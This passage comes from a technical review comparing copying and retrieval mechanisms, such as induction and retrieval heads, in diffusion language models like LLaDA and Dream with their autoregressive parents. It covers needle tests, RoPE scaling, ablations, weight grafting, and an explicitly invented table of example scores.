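| LLaDA-8B-Base | Up to 23 points | Up to 3 points |
| LLaDA-8B-Instruct | Up to 27 points | Up to 10 points |

The paper's abstract therefore claims a serious effect only for models trained from scratch. Masks cause most of the harm to LLaDA's performance, while in Dream they are about as harmful as any other filler. Adding more distractor examples generally made the problem worse for LLaDA but not for Dream. On a wider set of tasks, including sentiment and news topics, 200 extra masks lowered LLaDA's score by up to 60 points and Dream's by no more than 12.

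Piskorz and colleagues suggest that masks are less integral to Dream because it started from autoregressive weights, but their gradient measurements complicate this explanation. They calculated how strongly the answer's logit responds to a small change in each input embedding, on a normalized scale. In Dream-Base the average was 0.282 for the extra masks and 0.005 for ordinary tokens, and in LLaDA-Base it was 0.234 and 0.005. Dream is thus at least as sensitive as LLaDA to small changes in the mask embeddings, yet adding masks seldom changes its answer.

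The output shift is another possible explanation, because Dream predicts the answer from the last visible token and LLaDA from the first mask. A circuit inherited from Qwen2.5 could therefore start from the same kind of query in Dream as in the original model, and the masks would only add competing keys. Dream also differs from LLaDA in its starting weights and training data, so comparing the two models cannot separate these causes. Running the same test on a converted model without the shift could separate them.

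LLaDA's drop is also a good example of a failure that does not require a missing mechanism. Accuracy recovered when the model filled the masks over 40 steps instead of one, especially when it started with its most confident predictions. Piskorz and colleagues also fine-tuned LLaDA for about 1,200 steps on general instruction data with the loss

$$\mathcal L=\alpha\,\mathcal L_{\text{CE}}+\beta\,\mathcal L_{\text{TV}},\qquad \mathrm{TV}(p,q)=\tfrac12\sum_v|p(v)-q(v)|.$$

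The first term is the usual cross-entropy on the answer. The second measures the distance between the model's predictions for the same answer when different numbers of masks follow it. For instance, if extra masks move 0.3 of the probability from the right token to wrong ones, the distance is 0.3. Fine-tuning with both terms made the models much more robust, while cross-entropy alone did not have a similar effect. LLaDA could evidently use the examples before fine-tuning, but the masks interfered.

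### Finding a needle

The needle-in-a-haystack test, which Wu and colleagues used to identify retrieval heads, measures what those heads do more directly. *LongLLaDA* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applied it to LLaDA and Dream. LLaDA-8B found every needle in texts of up to 4,000 tokens, the length it was trained on, while Dream did so only up to about 2,000.

In longer texts, both models could still find needles near the end, as if they were using a sliding window. Llama 3 8B, the autoregressive model in the comparison, found every needle in texts up to its limit of 8,000 tokens but failed in longer texts wherever the needle was.

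On RULER, a broader set of long-context tests, LLaDA's base model scored 99.7 on needle tasks with 4,000-token prompts and Llama 3 scored 99.8, so a diffusion model can retrieve well without being converted from an autoregressive one. The gap was much larger on tasks that require combining information from many places, such as tracing a variable or finding the most common words, where LLaDA scored 65.2 and Llama 3 scored 98.1. Liu and colleagues left Dream out of these comparisons because it was initialized from an autoregressive model.

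Dream's limit of about 2,000 tokens is more informative about inheritance, because its parent, Qwen2.5-7B, is built to handle tens of thousands of tokens. If the parent's retrieval had survived intact, Dream should find needles well beyond 2,000 tokens. Its range instead matches the 2,048-token sequences used in its diffusion training, which suggests that conversion changed how retrieval works over distance. Liu and colleagues did not run Qwen2.5 in the same setup, however, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

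It may be a loss of range rather than of heads. These models encode position by rotating queries and keys, so that an attention logit depends on the distance between two tokens. For a distance $r$, the $n$th pair of a head's $d$ dimensions turns by the angle

$$r\,\theta_n,\qquad \theta_n=\beta^{-2n/d},$$

where $\beta$ is a fixed base. The first pairs go through many full turns within one training text. The last pairs turn so slowly that a longer text produces angles the model has never met. Multiplying $\beta$ by a factor $\lambda$ slows the rotation and brings those angles back into the familiar range, without any training. For a target length $t$, the factor is

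$$\lambda=\frac1\beta\left(\frac{t}{2\pi}\right)^{d/d_c},$$

with $d_c$ the number of dimensions that complete at least one turn within the training length. In LLaDA this is half of them and $\beta$ is 500,000, so for 8,192 tokens $\lambda$ is about 3.4, which Liu and colleagues round up to 4. With that setting LLaDA retrieved almost perfectly up to 8,000 tokens.

The same correction worked for Dream at 4,000 tokens. It leaves every weight matrix unchanged, so the heads that retrieve at 2,000 tokens can also retrieve at twice that distance once the angles are right. It is still unclear whether those heads came from Qwen2.5, because the correction would work both for inherited heads that conversion had retuned to short distances and for new heads that had never learned long ones.

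Retrieval also depended on the number of denoising steps. With one or four steps for a 32-token answer, LLaDA found no needles in texts longer than 8,000 tokens. With eight or sixteen, it could find them in roughly the last quarter of a 16,000-token text. This agrees with the general prediction that copying suffers when a model fills many tokens at once, but the evidence comes from LLaDA on texts beyond its training length. Testing the prediction in Dream, where the output shift gives a specific reason to expect the effect, would require varying the number of steps at context lengths within its normal range.

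### Removing the heads that look far away

Jeon and Ham connected this kind of behaviour to groups of heads. They wrote 700 short documents with three blanks in the middle. The text before the blanks identifies a client's project, and the text after them gives each project's codename, release channel and approver. To fill the blanks, a model has to find the project on the left and look up its details on the right, ignoring statements about other clients and projects. The evidence was 5 to 300 tokens away.

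Accuracy fell with distance in both LLaDA and Dream under the same analysis. Both models can find a single needle at distances much longer than the maximum of 300 tokens here, so the two-step lookup and the similar-looking distractors must make the task much harder.

The researchers then ranked the heads in each layer by the average distance over which they attend and set the output of the quarter with the longest distances to zero. This did more damage than removing the quarter with the shortest distances, especially when the evidence was far from the blanks. Dream showed the same pattern. They also checked the ranking's stability in LLaDA, where it hardly changed between documents (average rank correlation 0.94).

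Dream therefore depends on heads that attend to distant tokens when the evidence is far away. This result is reassuring but not very specific, because a quarter of Dream's heads is 196, about four times the 50 that Wu and colleagues had to switch off to ruin retrieval in autoregressive models. Average distance also identifies retrieval heads poorly. A head that puts 90 percent of its attention on a sink 400 tokens away has an average distance of at least 360, even if it never copies. Since Jeon and Ham did not analyse Qwen2.5, their result doesn't show whether the heads Dream needs served the same function before conversion.

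This test would not work as written on a causal model, because the details come after the blanks. One could move the blanks to the end, then test Qwen2.5 on that version and Dream on both. Any head that matters for both models in the rearranged documents would be a good candidate for inheritance, while one that matters for Dream only in the original layout would more likely be new.

### Answering with retrieved passages

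Dai and colleagues compared how much models gain from relevant passages in the prompt. They used five question sets, including Natural Questions and TriviaQA, and averaged accuracy and F1, which gives credit for partly matching answers.

| Model | Without passages | With passages | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 28.89 | 36.25 | 7.37 |
| Qwen | 28.09 | 37.74 | 9.64 |
| Dream | 26.16 | 39.39 | 13.23 |
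| LLaDA | 22.52 | 48.20 | 25.68 |

They conclude that diffusion models gain more than twice as much as autoregressive ones, 19.5 points against 8.5. The arithmetic is right, but the diffusion average depends heavily on LLaDA. The study's closest comparison of parent and descendant is between Qwen and Dream, and Dream gained only 1.4 times as much as Qwen. Dream also started 1.9 points lower and finished 1.7 points higher, so just over half of its additional gain comes from its lower score without the passages. That lower start could mean that the model lost some factual knowledge in conversion, which is separate from its ability to use a prompt.

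When given passages, Dream beat Qwen, the model it was converted from, by 4.5 accuracy points on Natural Questions and 3.8 on TriviaQA. It was slightly behind on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents, and on T-REx, which asks for a missing fact about a named thing. These results are roughly consistent with Dream either keeping and slightly improving Qwen's way of using passages or replacing it with one of similar quality.

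LLaDA's much higher scores are harder to explain. Two-way attention and the masked loss are probably not enough to produce them, since Dream has both and scored much lower. Perhaps Dream's inherited circuits already kept the training loss low enough that training did little to develop whatever LLaDA uses. The form of the answers may also explain part of the gap. On Natural Questions, LLaDA led Dream by 16.6 points in accuracy but only 6.6 in F1, so Dream often gave answers that overlapped with the expected one without matching it.

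Dai and colleagues also varied the position of the one useful document among distractors. The autoregressive models did worst when it was in the middle, while the diffusion models' accuracy changed much less. This seems to contradict Piskorz and colleagues, who found that diffusion models depend strongly on position, but the difference in tasks could explain it. A question about a named person or place usually shares words with the right passage, so an attention head can match them at any distance. In Piskorz and colleagues' few-shot tasks, the question shares little with the relevant examples beyond its format, and the model has to infer a rule from several of them while ignoring 40 others that follow a different rule. They chose these tasks because ordinary retrieval was too easy to reveal a position bias within the context lengths that Dream and LLaDA can handle.

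## Method: how to compare a parent with its descendant

Following one mechanism head by head from parent to descendant is a more direct comparison than benchmark scores or whole-circuit overlaps, which don't isolate copying. The six steps below do this for induction in Qwen2.5-7B and Dream-7B. They also work for retrieval heads if a hidden needle replaces the repeated tokens.

### Steps 1 and 2: the same prediction from the same text

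Step 1 is to find the position from which each model makes its prediction. Because of the output shift, Qwen2.5 and Dream both predict the token at position $i$ from position $i-1$, so that is where to measure induction heads in both models. A descendant without the shift needs measurements at both $i-1$ and the blank at $i$, because an inherited head that still works at $i-1$ could otherwise seem to have vanished.

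Step 2 is to give both models the same context. *Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models* (Fedorchenko and Alumäe, 2026) looks for induction heads in language models that transcribe speech. Its test sequences contain a start token, 50 random tokens and the same 50 again, and it averages over 40 sequences. An autoregressive model needs only one pass per sequence to make all 49 predictions that can use the repetition. Dream needs a separate pass for each prediction, with a mask in place of the token to be predicted and all later text removed. Its input is then exactly the context Qwen2.5 has for that prediction, plus one mask. The 40 sequences take 1,960 short passes, which is very little computation for a 7B model.

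The score is the gain in log probability over a control sequence that has the same mask but no repetition, as in the small-model experiments. Kong and colleagues likewise kept the masks and the denoising schedule fixed and changed only the visible text. A graded score also avoids discarding items that one model gets wrong. For the Qwen pair, the filter Kong and colleagues used kept 86 percent of the name-task items but only 20 percent of the Countdown puzzles.

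However, a text with a single mask is unusual input for a diffusion model. In the small diffusion models of Catruna and Radoi, adding distant masks raised the uncertainty at a blank by 0.29 to 0.45 nats, even though the nearby text stayed the same. Dream's behavior also changes during generation. *Steering Without Breaking* (Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah, 2026) compared Dream's predictions at already visible positions with the final text. Agreement peaked at 97.6 percent halfway through generation and fell to 66.4 percent at the last step. Dream's loss ignores visible tokens, so its predictions at blanks may still be good, but testing only one mask fraction would be unwise.

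Adding masks after the blank raises the fraction of masked tokens without hiding any text available to the parent. A version with neutral filler in place of the extra masks controls for length. If the test covers several denoising steps, Qwen2.5 should receive the same finished text as its descendant at each step, and only blanks with complete text to their left are comparable.

### Step 3: score every head

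Each of the 784 heads in either model gets two scores: the share of attention from the prediction position to the source token, and how much the head's output raises that token's logit. Attention alone is not enough. *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, a 2026 paper on the training examples that promote induction heads, found that a probe for attention patterns alone identified those examples less well than a probe covering the whole head.

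The next step is to compare heads with the same index, meaning the same layer and the same position in that layer. This makes sense only because Dream started from Qwen2.5's weights. In separately trained models, the same kinds of heads appear at different indices.

If 20 heads pass the test in each 7B model, two unrelated sets would share about 0.5 heads on average ($20\times20/784$), so ten shared heads would be far above chance. As with circuit overlap, measuring Qwen2.5 twice gives the upper limit, here using fresh random sequences.

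### Step 4: ablate the matched heads

Scores identify candidate heads, and ablation tests whether the model's behavior depends on them. The averaging method from the small-model experiments works here too, applied first to single heads and then to the whole group, because a backup head can hide the effect of removing a single head.

The heads should be chosen on one set of prompts and tested on another. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026), a study of how the name task develops during training, also calculated the replacement averages from names and sentence templates that did not occur in the test prompts. This keeps the replacement from introducing a competing name.

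The control should be random heads from the same layers, since removing anything from an important layer may harm performance. Fedorchenko and Alumäe used this control when they stopped ten induction heads in a Llama model from attending to the speech input. The word error rate rose from about 3.5 percent to between 7.1 and 8.3 percent, but did not change when they did the same to random heads.

Their method blocks a head's attention to chosen positions and leaves the rest of the head working. It would also be useful for Dream. Blocking an induction head's attention to the source tests whether the head copies from there. Blocking its attention to the blank tests for the false match. If copying improves, the blank was drawing attention away from the source.

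Single ablations can also exaggerate a head's importance. In the same Llama model, blocking one head raised the error rate to 45 to 56 percent. When a second head in the same layer, which wrote in nearly the opposite direction, was blocked as well, the error rate was only 3.8 to 7.2 percent. Most of the errors from the single ablation occurred because the second head's output was no longer cancelled. A descendant could therefore seem to depend heavily on a head that contributes little to copying.

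### Step 5: exchange activations and weights

Copying a head's output from one model into the other tests whether the head can do the job of its counterpart. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, did this with Llama-7B and versions of it fine-tuned on arithmetic, using a task that requires remembering which object is in which box. They ran Llama-7B and a fine-tuned model on the same prompt and copied the outputs of selected heads from the fine-tuned model into Llama-7B. Replacing the outputs of the heads that fetch the answer alone raised Llama-7B to the fine-tuned models' accuracy.

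For induction, one would copy the output of Qwen2.5's head at the second A into Dream. If the right token becomes more likely, Dream's later layers can still use the parent head's output. But that output already contains the answer, so the test cannot show whether Dream's own head would have found it.

*Dynamic Weight Grafting* (Nief, Reber and colleagues, 2025) points out that patching an activation also overwrites the information that earlier layers put into it. The paper avoids this by exchanging weight matrices at chosen components and positions and letting the model compute everything else. In Dream, one would restore a head's original Qwen2.5 weights and measure copying again.

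Comparing the two exchanges helps locate a change. If the parent head's output works in Dream but its weights do not, Dream's later layers can still use that output, and the head's input has probably changed. For example, Dream's previous-token head might now write its labels in different directions. If both exchanges work, the two heads are close to interchangeable.

Partial success is normal even within a single training run. Dahiya and Blondin transplanted a head's final weights into an early checkpoint of the same model and recovered 35 to 68 percent of the improvement seen by the end of training. In Qwen2.5-7B and Dream, seven heads share each set of key and value matrices, so replacing those matrices for one head also alters the other six. Starting with the query and output matrices is safer because each head has its own.

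### When directions need a map

Researchers can measure attention scores and run ablations within each model, so these methods do not require the two models to represent information in the same directions. Patching activations, exchanging weights or transferring feature dictionaries between models does require this. If conversion had rotated Dream's internal directions, a patch from Qwen2.5 could fail even if the corresponding heads in both models performed the same function.

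Model stitching addresses this by learning a map between the hidden states of two models. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, used affine maps, which multiply a state by a matrix and add a constant vector. For Dream and Qwen2.5 at layer $\ell$ and position $i$, one would choose $P$ and $b$ to minimize

$$\sum_i\big\lVert P\,h^{\text{Qwen}}_{\ell,i}+b-h^{\text{Dream}}_{\ell,i}\big\rVert^2.$$

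Chen and colleagues worked with models of different sizes from the same family. When they started processing a text in GPT-2 small and finished in GPT-2 medium, the loss was 3.08, compared with 3.07 for the small model alone and 2.77 for the medium model alone. The map between the two models therefore preserved nearly all of the small model's predictive performance.

The simplest way to compare a parent's states with its descendant's is directly, without a map. The next steps are to try a rotation and then a general affine map. If the states agree without a map, conversion preserved the directions. If they agree only after a learned map, much of the information survived in different directions, but this is little evidence about whether the same heads produce it. One should fit the map on ordinary text and test it on repeated sequences. A comparison with LLaDA always needs a map and a way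 to align the two tokenizers.

The logit lens raises a similar issue. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that the lens assumes an intermediate state already has the format the output layer expects, and that its results are only correlational. This assumption can fail badly. In MDLM, a small diffusion model, Zhou and colleagues found that the plain lens matched the final text in at most 8 percent of positions, while a lens that included the model's adjustment for the noise level reached 87 percent. In Dream, the plain lens reached 93 percent, but its predictions became readable only around layer 22, so a copying head in layer 10 could work well even if its output looked meaningless through the lens.

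The lens also has to account for the output shift. In "A ____ C", one reads Dream's prediction for the blank from the state at A, because Dream uses the state at the blank to predict C. One can check this by applying the lens to the last layer, where it should reproduce the model's actual prediction for the blank.

### Step 6: repeat during conversion

Comparing the finished models covers only the start and end of conversion. A head could stop copying when the model is first allowed to attend to later tokens and then recover, or it could keep copying throughout, and its final scores might be the same in both cases. Testing checkpoints saved during conversion would distinguish the two.

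The early checkpoints matter most. Dahiya and Blondin followed the name task in Pythia-160M, a small autoregressive model. Accuracy in choosing between the two names fell to 32 percent at step 2,000, well below chance, and later rose to nearly 100 percent. The loss on ordinary text fell steadily throughout, so a loss curve would not have revealed the dip. The model they trained separately had a checkpoint every 50 steps around the dip, while the official one had a checkpoint every 1,000. Anyone converting a model should save checkpoints about as often as they did at the start and while attention is opening, and less often afterwards.

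### Deciding between inherited, rebuilt and lost

The following scores are invented. Suppose repetition is worth 5.0 nats in the parent and 4.8 in the descendant, and four heads stand out:

| Head (invented) | Attention on source, parent | Attention on source, descendant | Drop when ablated, parent | Drop when ablated, descendant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a6.h3 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| a9.h11 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 1.3 | 0.1 |
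| a14.h2 | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| a17.h5 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.0 | 1.6 |

Conversion preserved a6.h3, but a14.h2 no longer copies, and a17.h5 is new. Head a9.h11 still attends to the source, but removing it has little effect. Its output may have become useless, or another head may compensate when it is removed. Attention patterns alone would suggest that two of the parent's three heads survived, whereas the single ablations support only one.

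Suppose that removing the parent's three heads together costs the parent 4.6 nats and the descendant 2.5. That is 92 percent of the parent's copying but only 52 percent of the descendant's. The circuit is then partly inherited and partly rebuilt. More generally, the results would count as follows:

| Result | Copying in the descendant | Removing the parent's induction heads | Removing the new heads |
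|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited | Similar to the parent's | Removes most of it | Has little effect |
| Partly rebuilt | Similar to the parent's | Removes part of it | Removes part of it |
| Rebuilt | Similar to the parent's | Does no more than removing random heads | Removes most of it |
| Lost | Near zero in every fair test | Has nothing to remove | Has nothing to remove |

A fair test of whether copying has been lost has to include the easiest conditions: a visible left neighbour, a nearby source and one token per step. If copying works there but fails with many masks, the mechanism exists but something interferes with it. These verdicts apply only to copying that the parent could do, so a circuit that fills a blank from its right neighbour alone counts as an addition.

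### How much ordinary training changes

There is no natural cutoff for "most of it", so the comparison needs a baseline from further training without a change to diffusion. Prakash and colleagues provide one. They found 72 heads that together reproduce Llama-7B's full accuracy on the box task, then kept only those heads in three fine-tuned models and replaced the output of every other head with an average:

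| Model | Full model | Only Llama-7B's 72 heads | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 66% | 66% | 100% |
| Vicuna, tuned on conversations | 67% | 65% | 97% |
| Goat, tuned on arithmetic with small updates | 82% | 73% | 89% |
| FLoat, tuned on arithmetic with all weights | 82% | 72% | 88% |

Random sets of heads of the same size scored about zero, so the old circuit still accounted for most of the performance. When the team traced Goat and FLoat separately, each circuit had 175 heads and contained roughly all of the original 72. Even if it contained all 72, the Jaccard overlap would be only $72/175\approx0.41$. Dream could therefore have inherited much of Qwen2.5's circuit even if the overlap between them is modest. Testing the descendant with only the parent's heads kept would be a valuable addition to step 4.

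*Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi, 2026) gives a baseline for how many retrieval heads survive further training. The researchers trained nine autoregressive models, each with 0.6 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens and then on another 8 billion tokens in much longer sequences. Across the nine models, a total of 52 heads passed Wu and colleagues' retrieval test before the second stage. Afterwards, 51 of them still passed, along with 14 heads that had not passed before.

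This second stage was 8 percent as long as the original training, compared with about 3 percent for Dream's conversion. If Dream had lost half of Qwen2.5's retrieval heads, the loss would be far greater than expected from ordinary training. But this baseline is rough, because each small model had only a few retrieval heads and the team adjusted the attention scale when testing the earlier checkpoints.

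Tokui and colleagues also repeated the second stage with all attention matrices frozen. Long-context scores still rose by 7.4 points in the models with the widest heads, but did not rise in those with the narrowest. A head can therefore become more useful even when its weights don't change.

### Control models

The easiest control to run is Qwen2.5 with its causal mask removed and no further training. A rare token can stand in for the mask symbol, and trying a few others will show whether the choice matters. If an induction head fails as soon as the causal mask is removed but works in Dream, the conversion training repaired it. If the head still works without the causal mask but fails in Dream, the conversion training caused the failure.

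A second copy of Qwen2.5 should be trained on Dream's data with ordinary next-token prediction, using the same number of tokens and the same learning rates. Heads that change in both models do so because of the data or the extra training, so only changes beyond those in the second copy can be due to diffusion. Matching all 580 billion tokens would be expensive, but a shorter pair of runs could cover the early phase. A further run with masked training and causal attention would separate the effect of the loss from that of two-way attention.

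A diffusion model with the same architecture, trained from random weights, would show which mechanisms masked training produces by itself. Its head indices would not correspond to those of the converted model, so one would compare the kinds of heads, their depth and the effect of removing them. If Dream and this control had the same next-token heads and two-way matching, Dream's new parts would probably be what diffusion training normally produces. Ye and colleagues' two 1B models, one converted and one trained from random weights, are already close to this design.

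Converting the attention-only autoregressive models of Catruna and Radoi while recording every head may be both the smallest control and the most informative. The conversion could be run with and without the output shift, and with attention opened suddenly or gradually. That makes four recipes, or twelve runs with three random seeds each. The experiment should include three-layer models because, without the shift, two layers leave no room for a head that moves the old circuit's result into the blank. Testing only two-layer models could therefore make rebuilding look more common than it is in a model as deep as Dream.
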